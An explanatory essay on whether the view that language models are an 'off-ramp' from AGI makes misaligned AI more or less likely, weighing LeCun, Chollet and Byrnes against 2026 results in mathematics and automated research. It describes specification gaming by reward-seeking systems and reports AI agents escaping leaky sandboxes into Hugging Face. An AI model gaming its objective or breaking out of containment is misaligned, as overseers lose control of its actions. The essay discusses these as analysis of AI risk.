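# Whether the limits of language models lower or raise the risk of misaligned AI

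## What is the off-ramp claim, and how could it bear on misalignment risk?

Large language models (LLMs) are the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers first train them to predict text, then adjust them to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks on a computer. Many of the people building them expect this work to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and do the full range of intellectual work people can. Some prominent researchers disagree and regard language models as an off-ramp from the highway to AGI, meaning that developing them further will not lead there.

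People draw opposite conclusions about safety from that view. Some infer that dangerous AI must be a long way off, since the systems people worry about are the wrong kind. Others infer that the danger will come from whatever replaces language models, and that the replacement may be harder to control. The disagreement depends on how developers make a language model and what the critics would put into a successor.

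### How developers make a language model

In pretraining, the first stage, developers collect a large share of the text on the public internet and train a network to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). The network gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After "She put the kettle on the", a half-trained model might give "stove" a probability of 0.30 and spread the rest over "table", "shelf" and thousands of others. If the real text continues with "stove", the error for that step is −ln 0.30, about 1.2, and the training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers so that "stove" gets a higher probability next time. To generate text, the model picks a token from its own distribution, adds it to the text and predicts again, a process called autoregressive generation.

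In March 2024, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a language model's typical training set held about 10¹³ tokens of text (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through it. Training on this text produces a very good mimic. Given a question, a purely pretrained model may answer it, or may write five more questions, because exam papers list one question after another.

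Developers then train the model on human feedback. In the simplest version, people write good answers and the model learns to imitate them. In a more complex version, people rate several answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second network (a reward model) to predict the ratings. Developers then adjust the language model until its answers score well with the reward model. This is a form of reinforcement learning (RL), which makes actions more likely when they lead to higher reward. The reward model learns to predict what raters like, which may differ from what is true or useful.

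A later stage of training replaces the human judge with a program wherever a program can check the answer. For example, a model might be asked for 17 × 24 and make fifty attempts, showing its working each time. Each attempt is scored by whether it ends in 408, and training strengthens whatever the successful attempts had in common. In June 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* that optimistic friends in the field expected to add this within a couple of years. Labs have since made RL from verifiable rewards a routine part of training, especially for mathematics and code.

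### Reward, world models and planning

A reward function is the rule, usually a few lines of code, that scores an agent's situation or behaviour during training. Suppose a designer who wants a clean floor gives a robot vacuum cleaner one point per gram of dust it picks up. A robot that tips out its own bin and collects the same dust again will outscore one that cleans the room and stops. Researchers call this specification gaming, and it happens because anything the designer wanted but left out of the rule has no effect on the score.

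A world model is a learned predictor of how a situation will change, including in response to actions. LeCun gave Fridman the example of a car with a dashboard camera. Given the current view and a ten-degree right turn of the steering wheel, the model predicts roughly what the camera will show next. It has to get the road right but can ignore the leaves moving on the trees.

With a world model, a machine can plan. LeCun's example was moving a bottle to the left side of a table. The world model is a function *f* that predicts the next state, *s*′ = *f*(*s*, *a*), from the present state *s* and an action *a*. The objective is a function *C* that gets smaller as the bottle nears its place. The machine uses *f* to predict where a sequence of actions would lead, computes *C* at the end, and searches for the sequence that makes *C* smallest. Engineers have plotted rocket trajectories this way since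 the early 1960s, though with a model they wrote by hand. Longer tasks require planning in layers. Getting from an office in New York to Paris requires reaching the airport, which requires finding a taxi, which requires standing up from the chair. LeCun said nobody yet knew how to make a machine learn those layers for itself.

LeCun also called the reward model that developers use to train a chatbot very similar to the objective inside a planner. But developers use the reward model to adjust the chatbot's parameters, and after that the chatbot runs without it. A planner uses its objective every time it acts, and it will find whatever scores best, including outcomes that the objective's author never pictured. Model-based reinforcement learning combines the two ideas by learning from reward what to value and planning ways to get it.

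Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. LeCun told Fridman that a planner can go wrong because its world model is inaccurate or because its objective is not the one you wanted. If a robot drops a bottle because it misjudged the weight, it has made an ordinary error about the world. If it shoves a laptop off the table to clear a path because its objective covered only the bottle, it is misaligned, and better predictions would not help.

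The line is harder to draw with language models, since nobody writes their aims down in one place. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that LeCun said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed leaky sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. Leaky sandboxes may well explain how the agents got out, but the agents could still have been misaligned, because a system can follow its instructions to the letter and still do something that nobody who gave them intended, as the vacuum cleaner does.

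### The claim and its origin

LeCun (2023) used the off-ramp image in *On the highway towards Human-Level AI, Large Language Model is an off-ramp*, a thread that Azeem Azhar passed on in February 2023. He applied it to models that only react by predicting the next word, and added that pretrained transformers, the type of network underneath today's language models, were "clearly a component of the solution". The better-known wording comes from a London event on 9 April 2024, covered in The Next Web's *Meta’s AI chief* (2024), where he said that on the path to human-level intelligence, an LLM is "an off-ramp, a distraction, a dead end". He had made the same argument without that phrase in the Fridman interview a month earlier. On both occasions he listed four abilities that language models lack or have only in primitive form: reasoning, planning, persistent memory and an understanding of the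 physical world. In London he added that such systems could never reach human level "unless you change the architecture".

LeCun has not changed his position since. At Brown University in April 2026, he called the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). In Seoul that October, he acknowledged that language models excel at coding and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but said that most information about the real world is not like that (IT之家, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026, in Chinese).

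François Chollet, then a Google researcher and the creator of the Keras programming library, used the same metaphor for different reasons. He told Patel in June 2024 that he saw LLMs as "more of an off-ramp on the path to AGI". In his view, a language model is a vast store of patterns and small programs. Enlarging the store adds skill but not intelligence, which he defines as the ability to cope with something one has not prepared for. He would prefer a system that searches for new programs on the fly, with neural networks guiding the search, whereas LeCun favours a planner built on video. Chollet also said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by perhaps five to ten years, because it ended open publication at the leading labs and because the excitement over LLMs drew money and people away from other work.

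In its most defensible form, the off-ramp claim is that language models will always be bad at certain things that AGI requires, however good they become at the rest. This is compatible with their continued improvement. Chollet has long held that scaling up deep learning will continue to bring gains but will not produce AGI. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on how brain-like algorithms could lead to AGI, had used the word "plateau" for his own version of the claim but withdrew it in June 2026. He compared language models to chess engines, since each release of Stockfish easily beats the one before, yet no release will take over the world.

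People can still disagree about what counts as a language model. A commenter on Byrnes's essay distinguished three claims: "a bigger version of today's model will never do it", "a transformer trained only on text will never do it", and "no transformer language model will, whatever else changes". If a lab adds a world model and a planner to a pretrained transformer and gets AGI, both sides could fairly claim to be right, LeCun about the limits of language models and the lab about their having led to AGI. For safety, what the combined system optimises, and how, matters more than whether it counts as a language model.

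### Who holds what

People who accept the claim disagree about how dangerous AI is, and so do people who reject it. LeCun is the best-known sceptic who is not worried. TechSpot reported that when he was asked in 2024 whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity, he called the idea "complete B.S.", and he said much the same in October 2026 to Emily Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Byrnes shares the scepticism but is very worried. A third group, which includes Patel's friends, expects language models to reach human-level AI with further training and some additions, and its members also disagree about the danger. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, published a viral post in September 2026 which, as Constantin summarised it, described lab employees who think human extinction from AI is possible before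 the end of the 2020s.

### One route among several

The off-ramp claim is about only one route to AGI, so we can't infer from it how safe the other routes are or whether anyone will take them. Byrnes (2023) complains in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* that public debate keeps missing this. One of his examples is an essay by Venkatesh Rao, which concludes triumphantly that a text-trained model will never be a powerful agent, though an AI with a robot body might be. Byrnes replies that in that case people will obviously build the one with the body, and the discussion of risk should start there. Another example is Sarah Constantin's "Why I am not an AI doomer". Constantin accepts that AGI is possible, that it would kill everyone by default, and that preventing this is hard. She disputes only that it will come soon and by scaling up LLMs.

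A little arithmetic makes the structure clearer. Let *q* be the probability that the first AGI is a language model, *r*ₗ the chance of catastrophe if it is, and *r*ₛ the chance of catastrophe if it is something else. Given that AGI arrives, the risk is

*R* = *q* × *r*ₗ + (1 − *q*) × *r*ₛ

If, for illustration, *q* = 0.7, *r*ₗ = 10% and *r*ₛ = 20%, then *R* is 13%. Accepting the off-ramp claim sets *q* to zero, which raises *R* to 20%. If *r*ₛ were 5% instead, *R* would fall from 8.5% to 5%. The direction depends entirely on whether the successor is more or less dangerous than the language model, which the off-ramp claim doesn't address. Byrnes thinks the successor is slightly more dangerous. He writes that he would feel slightly less concerned if he believed LLMs were enough.

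Timing complicates the sum. Suppose the same person, on accepting the claim, also cuts the chance of AGI by 2040 from 80% to 40%. With the first set of numbers the risk by 2040 drops from 10.4% to 8%, even though the risk from AGI whenever it comes has gone up. Somebody who says the claim is reassuring and somebody who says it is alarming may therefore both be right, about different periods. (The sum also leaves out any harm that language models do without becoming AGI.)

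The off-ramp claim could, among other things, change when dangerous AI is expected to arrive. In 2024 LeCun put human-level AI at least a decade away and probably much more, and at Brown he said that within five years researchers might "at the very best" be convinced they were on a good path. Byrnes agrees that a sceptic can rule out the next year or so, but he sees little ground for confidence beyond that, since ten or twenty years is long enough to invent, refine and scale up new techniques.

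The claim could also change how hard the dangerous system is to align. The two sceptics, LeCun and Byrnes, picture nearly the same machine, one that plans towards objectives, but they disagree about how hard it would be to align. LeCun grants that LLMs are not controllable and thinks explicit objectives would fix this, because designers can write guardrails into them. Byrnes expects the version that learns its motives through reinforcement to be hard to align. The difficulty depends largely on whether people can get an objective right, or at least correct a wrong one in time.

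Another question is how much warning people would get. LeCun expects machines about as clever as a cat to arrive long before any as clever as a person, with guardrails improving along the way. Byrnes suspects that, with better algorithms, the computing power behind GPT-4 or far less would be plenty for transformative AI. If so, outsiders might not be able to see AGI coming by tracking ever larger and more expensive models.

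The last of the four is preparation, which extra years do not guarantee. Much recent alignment work studies features specific to language models, and Byrnes doubts that all of it would carry over to systems that raise older worries about goal-seeking agents. He has noticed that some colleagues, when asked, give at least a 50% chance that AGI won't come from LLMs, yet talk and work as though it certainly will. He acknowledges that the charitable explanation is that the language-model scenario is more urgent and easier to do something about.

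## What are language models said to lack, and how has the claim held up?

The off-ramp claim comes in three strengths. The weak claim is that predicting text will not by itself produce AGI. The middle claim is that it won't do so even with reinforcement learning and tools such as running code, searching the web and keeping files of notes. The strong claim is that no modification of a language model will ever produce AGI.

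Almost everyone now accepts the weak claim, including the leading labs, which all add reinforcement learning and tools to their models. LeCun's 2023 thread was mostly about models that only predict the next word, but by 2024 he was defending the middle claim. Byrnes also defends it, and Chollet's 2024 position was close to it, since he expected more deep learning to add skill but not intelligence.

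Fewer people are committed to the strong claim than you would think from the slogans. LeCun has called pretrained transformers a component of the solution. Byrnes expects artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, to come from a new paradigm. But in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he allows that it could instead come from somebody modifying language models until they can go far beyond human-made training data.

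### Why imitation might not teach a machine to learn

Byrnes's case for the middle claim rests on continual learning, the ability to keep gaining lasting knowledge and skills after initial training. Today's assistants mostly lack it. Developers adjust a model's weights, its internal numbers, during training and then freeze them. As *What are the real problems of continual learning?* explains, a model that has discussed a topic with you will remember nothing of it in the next conversation unless it wrote itself notes.

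Some people in the industry treat this as a memory problem that better notes or a longer context window (the text a model can read at once) would fix. Byrnes thinks this view is much too narrow. His standard example of real continual learning is AlphaZero, a 2017 program that started from random play and became an expert at board games by playing against itself. Its weights kept changing, later lessons built on earlier ones, and it found good moves that nobody had shown it. A 15-year-old who becomes a world expert by 35 has changed in a similar way, and no set of notes given to them at 15 would have the same effect.

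In March 2026 Byrnes argued that a language model could not pick up this ability by imitating learners who have it. Suppose a transformer learns to predict each move of a reinforcement learner that starts with random play and masters the Atari game Breakout over a million steps. The transformer's developers then freeze its weights and let it play on. Byrnes says it would not keep improving for another ten million moves or find strategies that its teacher never showed it. The teacher improves by repeatedly changing its weights, with each change building on the last. The imitator's weights are fixed, so it would have to reproduce that process in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it reads. An ideal imitator that could search through every possible program would find the teacher's learning algorithm and run it. A transformer can only find the closest approximation that a trained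 transformer can compute, and Byrnes thinks that is nowhere near the teacher's algorithm.

He expects the same with people. The diaries of a thousand people who spent a month on category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, would teach a model the theory and the usual beginners' mistakes, but not how a person makes sense of an unfamiliar subject.

Several papers report that transformers learned how to learn by watching a teacher. Byrnes is unconvinced because, as far as he can tell, the students only matched what they had seen their teachers do. He suggests ending the training data while the teacher is still improving, to see whether the student goes on to overtake it.

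Byrnes proposes a different test for language models, which is to train one on data with all linear algebra removed, put a linear algebra textbook in its context window, and ask it questions that go beyond the book. He predicts that the model would fail. A transformer passes text through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have worked out. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. If understanding the subject from scratch takes more steps than there are layers, the model can't finish, whereas a student would have learned the early steps weeks ago and remembered them. Nobody had run the test when Byrnes described it.

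Critics reply that models can think in writing. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning gets up to a million layers of processing in sequence, because each token it writes is fed back in as input. It could write itself an explanation of matrices that it can understand in its early layers, then move on to eigenvectors, and reinforcement learning could train it to write such explanations well. Byrnes answers that the written reasoning is just more textbook material, which the model has to understand in one pass with the same weights.

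The critic who argued this most forcefully agreed that current models would fail the test, and disputed only whether bigger ones would. He also doubted that the test matters for automating AI research, because that field already has well-developed concepts and much easy progress left to make with them. That seems logically right to me, since a model could fail to reinvent linear algebra and still be very good at using it.

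### The sealed box

Byrnes's larger test compares a population of language models with the human population. Between 30,000 BC and now, people with essentially the same brains invented science, technology and a world economy without training data from outside. Byrnes thinks that if millions of language models as we know them were sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, with a virtual world to experiment in, they could not build anything comparable.

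Very long context windows full of newly written textbooks would fail for the reason the linear algebra test illustrates. So the box needs a way to update the models' weights and a way to decide which new ideas to keep. If the models train on whatever seems right to them, a few mistakes get in, later reasoning builds on them, and the errors accumulate until the system's thinking is badly wrong. Byrnes concludes that ideas have to be selected by whether they work when the models act on them. Over the centuries, that selection would matter more and the original human text less. This is why he expects similar dangers whether superintelligence comes from a new paradigm or from modified language models.

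### Whether repeated retraining would be enough

Humans die, and much of what humanity knows survives because each generation teaches the next. Labs could similarly have a million copies of one model each collect a week of experience, then train the next model on it.

Simply retraining a model on its own outputs can't improve it. Suppose the model gives each possible output *x* a probability *p*(*x*). Retraining on those outputs means finding the distribution *q* that minimises the expected error, −Σ *p*(*x*) ln *q*(*x*). The minimum is at *q* = *p*, which is the original model. Sampling in a way that favours the likelier outputs makes the result worse. One common setting squares the probabilities and rescales them. A model that is 60% sure of one of two answers would then become 69% sure after one round of retraining, 84% after two and 96% after three, without having seen any evidence.

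So developers have to train on work that has passed a check. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often do the checking. Byrnes considers this an important difference from human progress, since people did mathematics for millennia without proof-checking software. In other fields, the check would have to come from experiments or human reviewers, which is slower, and a sealed box would have to supply those checks itself.

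Even people who share Byrnes's starting point disagree about whether this will be enough. One critic, who had long argued that fixed weights would not be enough, now weakly favours the view that occasional fine-tuning, or distillation of a model's own reasoning, will be sufficient, partly because the more sceptical view had led to worse predictions. Distillation here means training the weights to reproduce what the model could previously do only by reasoning at length or with extra text in its context.

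*What are the real problems of continual learning?* reports that researchers used to worry most about catastrophic interference, where training a network on a new task wrecks its performance on old ones. Large pretrained networks suffer from this much less. Labs train their models in several very different stages, which would not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the last. Cumulative learning, where knowing one thing makes the next easier to learn, remains weak. Combining notes, retrieval of old documents and distillation might fix that, though cost and technical difficulty may have held this back. Or developers may need to remove the hard boundary between what a model picks up from its context and what it stores in its weights, a boundary that brains don't have.

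### The mathematics results

In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Williams (2026) describes what followed in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result. The same day, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several different checkers.

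These proofs were not in anyone's training data. If the middle claim means that language models with reinforcement learning and tools can only repeat what people already know, it is false.

The results are weaker evidence about the sealed box, because people did part of the work. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge chose the direction of the search, which began in a simpler mathematical setting, and that he says Claude made a key suggestion near the end of the argument. It is also unclear how much anybody has learned from the proof so far. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". The proof may contain new concepts that other mathematicians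 or models could build on, but checking that it is valid does not reveal whether it does.

### The research results

AI research is a better test than mathematics in one respect, because much of it has no automatic check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks that staff had handed to them, without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main figures:

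| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The mix of tasks changed over those months, so some of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Staff complained about the agents' research judgment. When asked about ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, a recent model, they credited people, though they said an agent had helped produce key insights for its successor. In September OpenAI had written that people still set its research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

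*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) directly tests judgment about experiments with eight open-ended AI research problems. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, carries out the experiments. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a data-centre chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and compared models with the best human attempt on each. The score measures compute efficiency, so a model that matches the best human attempt with half the experimental computing scores 2.

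Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, scored 2.3, meaning it needed about 43% of the computing the expert needed. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so it is fairly certain that the model was more efficient than the expert, but not by how much. Efficiency at the frontier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The trend did not speed up when measured by final performance.

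TasteVal gives the model a problem to work on. Models seem to be worse at choosing problems, which is harder to score. For *TASTE*, a separate benchmark, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced AI safety researchers compare research proposals and kept 92 pairs on which agreement was high. Another human researcher would agree with the preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

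There is also evidence about AI's combined effect on a lab. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. The Rundown AI notes that the estimate did not come from a controlled experiment and that Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of the pace of progress because of AI.

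### What the sceptics now claim

LeCun said in Seoul in October 2026 that current AI reproduces accumulated human knowledge except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, in Korean). He still wants a new kind of system that would let robots take actions nobody trained them for. But the exception covers the strongest results, and it is a big one because AI is itself software. If language models can go beyond human knowledge in software development, it's no longer clear why they couldn't do so in the rest of AI research.

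Byrnes no longer uses the word "plateau" and now predicts that particular abilities will stay weak. He has also said that if he had been forced to guess earlier, he would have underestimated what language models can do today. He points out that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on specialised data and training environments, much of it aimed at coding, and warns against generalising from the models' success there. Byrnes has named some of the weak abilities in advance, which matters because a claim like his is easy to defend if the abilities are named only after the results are in. In one case that is easy to test, he guesses that if he spent a year inventing a strange programming language and kept it off the internet, a coding agent would be worse at using it than he would be.

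Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a different argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect rapid improvement to continue but see a growing gap between tasks whose results someone can verify and open-ended ones. The 2026 results mostly fit this view. The Riemann proof could be checked perfectly and TasteVal was scored, while the research proposals could be compared only by human opinion, and the models did much worse on them. The gap may still narrow, and one OpenAI researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last.

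These results don't test the weak claim, because every one of these systems had reinforcement learning and tools as well as pretraining. The middle claim no longer holds for solving hard problems, doing several hours of research unaided or designing experiments. Its part about accumulation has not been refuted, because people chose the problems, the work lasted days or weeks at most, and no group of models had to build a new field on top of its own discoveries. I give that part real weight because both the argument about layers and the reported weakness in cumulative learning support it, but nobody has tested it.

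The strong claim is untested too. Labs have several ways to let a model keep updating its weights, and none of the 2026 results shows that these methods must fail or that they will work.

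## If language models fall short, is dangerous AI far away?

Many people move from the off-ramp claim to reassurance in a single step: language models will never become AGI, so AGI is a long way off. The step only works with a premise that people seldom state. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Language models will never become AGI.
2. No other route to AGI is close.
3. Therefore AGI is a long way off.

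(The argument also assumes that AI short of AGI can't do serious harm, which is a separate matter.)

Nearly all the evidence people offer that dangerous AI is far away is about language models' fixed weights, weak cumulative learning and poor grasp of the physical world. This evidence has little bearing on how close other routes to dangerous AI are. In October 2025, a sceptic's long forum essay against near-term AGI pointed out that about three-quarters of AI experts doubt that scaling up language models will lead to AGI. That is a good reason to take seriously the claim that language models are an off-ramp, but an expert can share this doubt and still think another method will get there in five years.

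### The case that nothing else is close

AI researchers have a long record of expecting too much. LeCun said at Brown University that human-level AI was almost certainly harder than people think, because over 70 years it had "always been much harder than we thought". Funding collapsed in the mid-1970s and again at the end of the 1980s, periods known as AI winters, after researchers had promised far more than they delivered. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to outdo radiologists within about five years, but hospitals still employ them.

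The difficulty of understanding the brain also gives the sceptic some support. A successor to language models might copy the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, but nobody can explain how the cortex works. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. After decades of work and billions of dollars, neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do. Some come with simulations, which Byrnes calls unimpressive toys.

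Chollet complains that language models drew money and talent away from other approaches. If he is right, those approaches are probably not close to finished, which is another reason to think dangerous AI is far away.

The forum sceptic put the chance of AGI by 2032 at well under 0.1%, with more than 95% confidence. The sceptic argued that nobody can predict when a successor to language models will be discovered, because nobody knows what it is. Even if it were discovered soon, in the sceptic's view, turning the first idea into a working AGI would almost certainly take more than seven years, too long to meet the 2032 date. It would take even longer if every experiment needed as much computing power as a brain. A common estimate for the brain is 10¹⁸ operations a second, about what each of the three fastest supercomputers can do.

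One respondent argued that few people in 2018, when the language-model paradigm amounted to a paper or two, could have foreseen its progress. In their view, most people would have thought it extremely unlikely that within seven years companies would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the paradigm, and that the resulting systems would pass doctoral exams and solve olympiad problems. The sceptic answered that seven years had passed and language models still weren't AGI.

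That doesn't justify odds of less than one in 1,000, though it is a fair answer to anyone who thinks seven years is plenty. If one paradigm got this far in seven years, it's hard to be nearly certain that another couldn't get somewhat further in the same time.

The point about computing is also weaker than it looks. A commenter on Byrnes's essay estimated that a human lifetime involves perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations, which would cost about $200,000 to run, falling to perhaps $30,000 within five years. The sceptic's estimate of 10¹⁸ operations a second comes to about 10²⁷ operations over 30 years, which would cost some $600 million at the commenter's starting price. The largest labs could afford that, though small research groups couldn't.

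### How long a new paradigm might take

In June 2025, Byrnes's guess was "probably 5 to 25 years", or between 2030 and 2050. He added that nobody knows, and he defended the range against both shorter and longer estimates.

He answers people who think the range is too short by pointing out that only five years separate 2018, when by his reckoning language models did not exist, from GPT-4 in 2023. Developers also had to build huge data centres and train a large pool of experts in that time, and the developers of a successor would start with both. All of deep learning was a backwater as recently as 2012. Other people think the range is too long, and he replies that some problems stay hard for decades, so nobody can rule out 2050. He also doubts that anyone will get there in under five years, judging by where researchers are now.

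In the 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander first asks how different the new paradigm has to be from the current one. LeCun thinks the first AGI could still be a deep learning system, though not a language model. Gary Marcus, another prominent critic of language models, expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else. So the missing discovery might be about as big as the transformer, which dates from 2017, or as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010.

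He then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on. His figures can be reproduced with a simple version, in which the chance of another breakthrough within the next *s* years is *s* / (*t* + *s*) if *t* years have passed since the last one of that size. Nine years after the transformer, the chance of something equally big within three years is 3/12, or 25%. Sixteen years after deep learning, the chance of something that big reaches 25% in a little over five years.

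Alexander notes that a wait of three to five years is about what people who expect language models to be enough for AGI already predict. He regards it as an upper limit, because the number of AI researchers is growing fast and AI will increasingly help them. He also expects a shorter gap between discovery and use. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, which they have now done.

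Alexander's rule is crude. In 2018, a year after the transformer, it would have given a 75% chance of something equally big by 2021, and by his own reckoning nothing that big has arrived since. It also estimates the wait for another discovery as big as the transformer, which may not be enough for AGI. Sceptics think neither deep learning nor the transformer was enough, so two or three more such discoveries might be needed. The estimate is a good reason to doubt anyone who is sure that AGI is decades away, but a much weaker reason to expect it soon.

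### A worked example

Suppose that AGI could arrive by way of language models at a rate of 10% a year, and by some other route at a rate of 3% a year. These numbers are invented. If the rates stay constant and the routes are independent, the chance that AGI has arrived after *t* years is

1 − e^(−(0.10 + 0.03) × *t*)

If we accept the off-ramp claim, the 10% becomes zero and the 3% stays the same. The first two rows of the table show the effect, and the other rows vary the 3%.

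| Assumption | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Both routes open (10% and 3% a year) | 73% | 93% |
| Other route only, 3% a year | 26% | 45% |
| Other route only, nothing for five years, then 3% | 14% | 36% |
| Other route only, 3% for five years, then 6% | 36% | 65% |
| Other route only, 6% from the start | 45% | 70% |

If language models can't lead to AGI, its median arrival date moves from about five years away to about 23, and the chance of AGI within five years drops from 48% to 14%. Anyone who worried mainly about the next few years has good reason to worry less.

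Yet with only the other route left, the chance of AGI is still about one in four within a decade and close to even within 20 years. The off-ramp claim rules out one route to AGI, but by itself it doesn't make the others any slower. To show that AGI is remote, a sceptic has to argue that the 3% yearly chance is too high. If "remote" means less than a 5% chance in 20 years, the yearly chance has to be below about 0.26%, or one in 390, for all other approaches combined, including those nobody has thought of yet.

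The third row allows for a fair objection to the constant rate, which is that a method nobody has invented is less likely to produce AGI next year than in 15 years' time. The probability of AGI within 20 years is still more than one in three. The commenter who estimated the cost of a lifetime of brain computation thought that cheap computing and rising investment did not, on their own, justify a probability above about 25% within ten years, which is close to the figure in the second row.

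### What would happen to the search

The example treats the two routes as independent, but they compete for money, chips and people. If language models stopped improving, some of those resources would be freed up, which could change the 3%.

Alexander expects the rate to rise. He argues that while language models still turn more computing into better results, the leading labs don't need a new paradigm and won't risk pursuing one. If scaling stopped improving results, he thinks the labs would spend a few confused months trying proposals they already had, and then progress would resume at about its old pace. Byrnes made a related point in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, where he guessed that scaling and the search for better algorithms trade off, so slowing one would speed up the other. If the rate doubled to 6% after five years, as in the fourth row, the chance within 20 years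 would rise from 45% to 65%.

In the AI winters, when earlier methods disappointed, much of the money left AI altogether instead of moving to the next idea. A collapse in the value of language models could likewise frighten investors away from AI as a whole. If the 3% annual chance fell to 1%, the chance would be about 10% within ten years and 18% within 20. The data centres and trained researchers would still exist, though, and computing might become cheaper for people with unfashionable ideas. Some investors are already backing alternatives. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised over $1 billion for world models while language models were still improving.

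Alexander's mechanism also depends on a stall, and the off-ramp claim doesn't predict one. On Byrnes's current version, language models could keep getting better and more profitable for many years while still lacking something that AGI requires. Without a stall to confuse them, the labs would have little reason to switch, and the alternatives might stay short of money for a long time. This seems to be the strongest argument that AGI is far away, and it differs from the usual one, in which the industry's progress stalls.

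In that scenario, however, very good language models would help with the search. Byrnes expected in 2025 that they would be useful in the way that PyTorch (a standard programming library for AI) and Google are, but would not become researchers themselves. Evidence since then suggests they are more useful than he expected. Besides METR's estimate of Anthropic's faster progress, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude was leading more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day to over $7,000 in one summer.

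These figures come from companies working mainly on language models, so they don't show that AI can invent a replacement for them. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening up new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI research needs this less than mathematics does, because labs care much more about whether a recipe improves training than about theory. He reports AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Many researchers had already identified attention, its central mechanism, as a way of passing information across long sequences.

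If the next paradigm, like the transformer, is a new combination of published ideas, language models are well suited to finding it. They may be much less help if it depends on an idea nobody has had, but they could still write code and run experiments for the people looking for it. That would be enough to raise the 3% somewhat.

### Would somebody have found it already?

Another defence of the missing premise is that a far better way of building AI would be so profitable that somebody would have found it by now if it were within reach. Byrnes associates this kind of argument with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. He concedes that technologies with huge profit potential rarely make a sudden leap that could have happened many years earlier, but he counts wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 among the exceptions. He also mentions the study of cause and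 effect in statistics, which confused people for decades until Judea Pearl and others gave it a simple framework.

Byrnes's main comparison, in June 2025, was the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody had proved it, even though a proof would have brought its finder $1 million and lasting fame. Byrnes thought this was little evidence of how complicated the proof was, since many proofs are elegant in hindsight but took a great deal of work to discover. He also considered the objection that companies would surely have solved it if they had spent billions of dollars on it, as they had on AI, and replied that they might have, but not necessarily.

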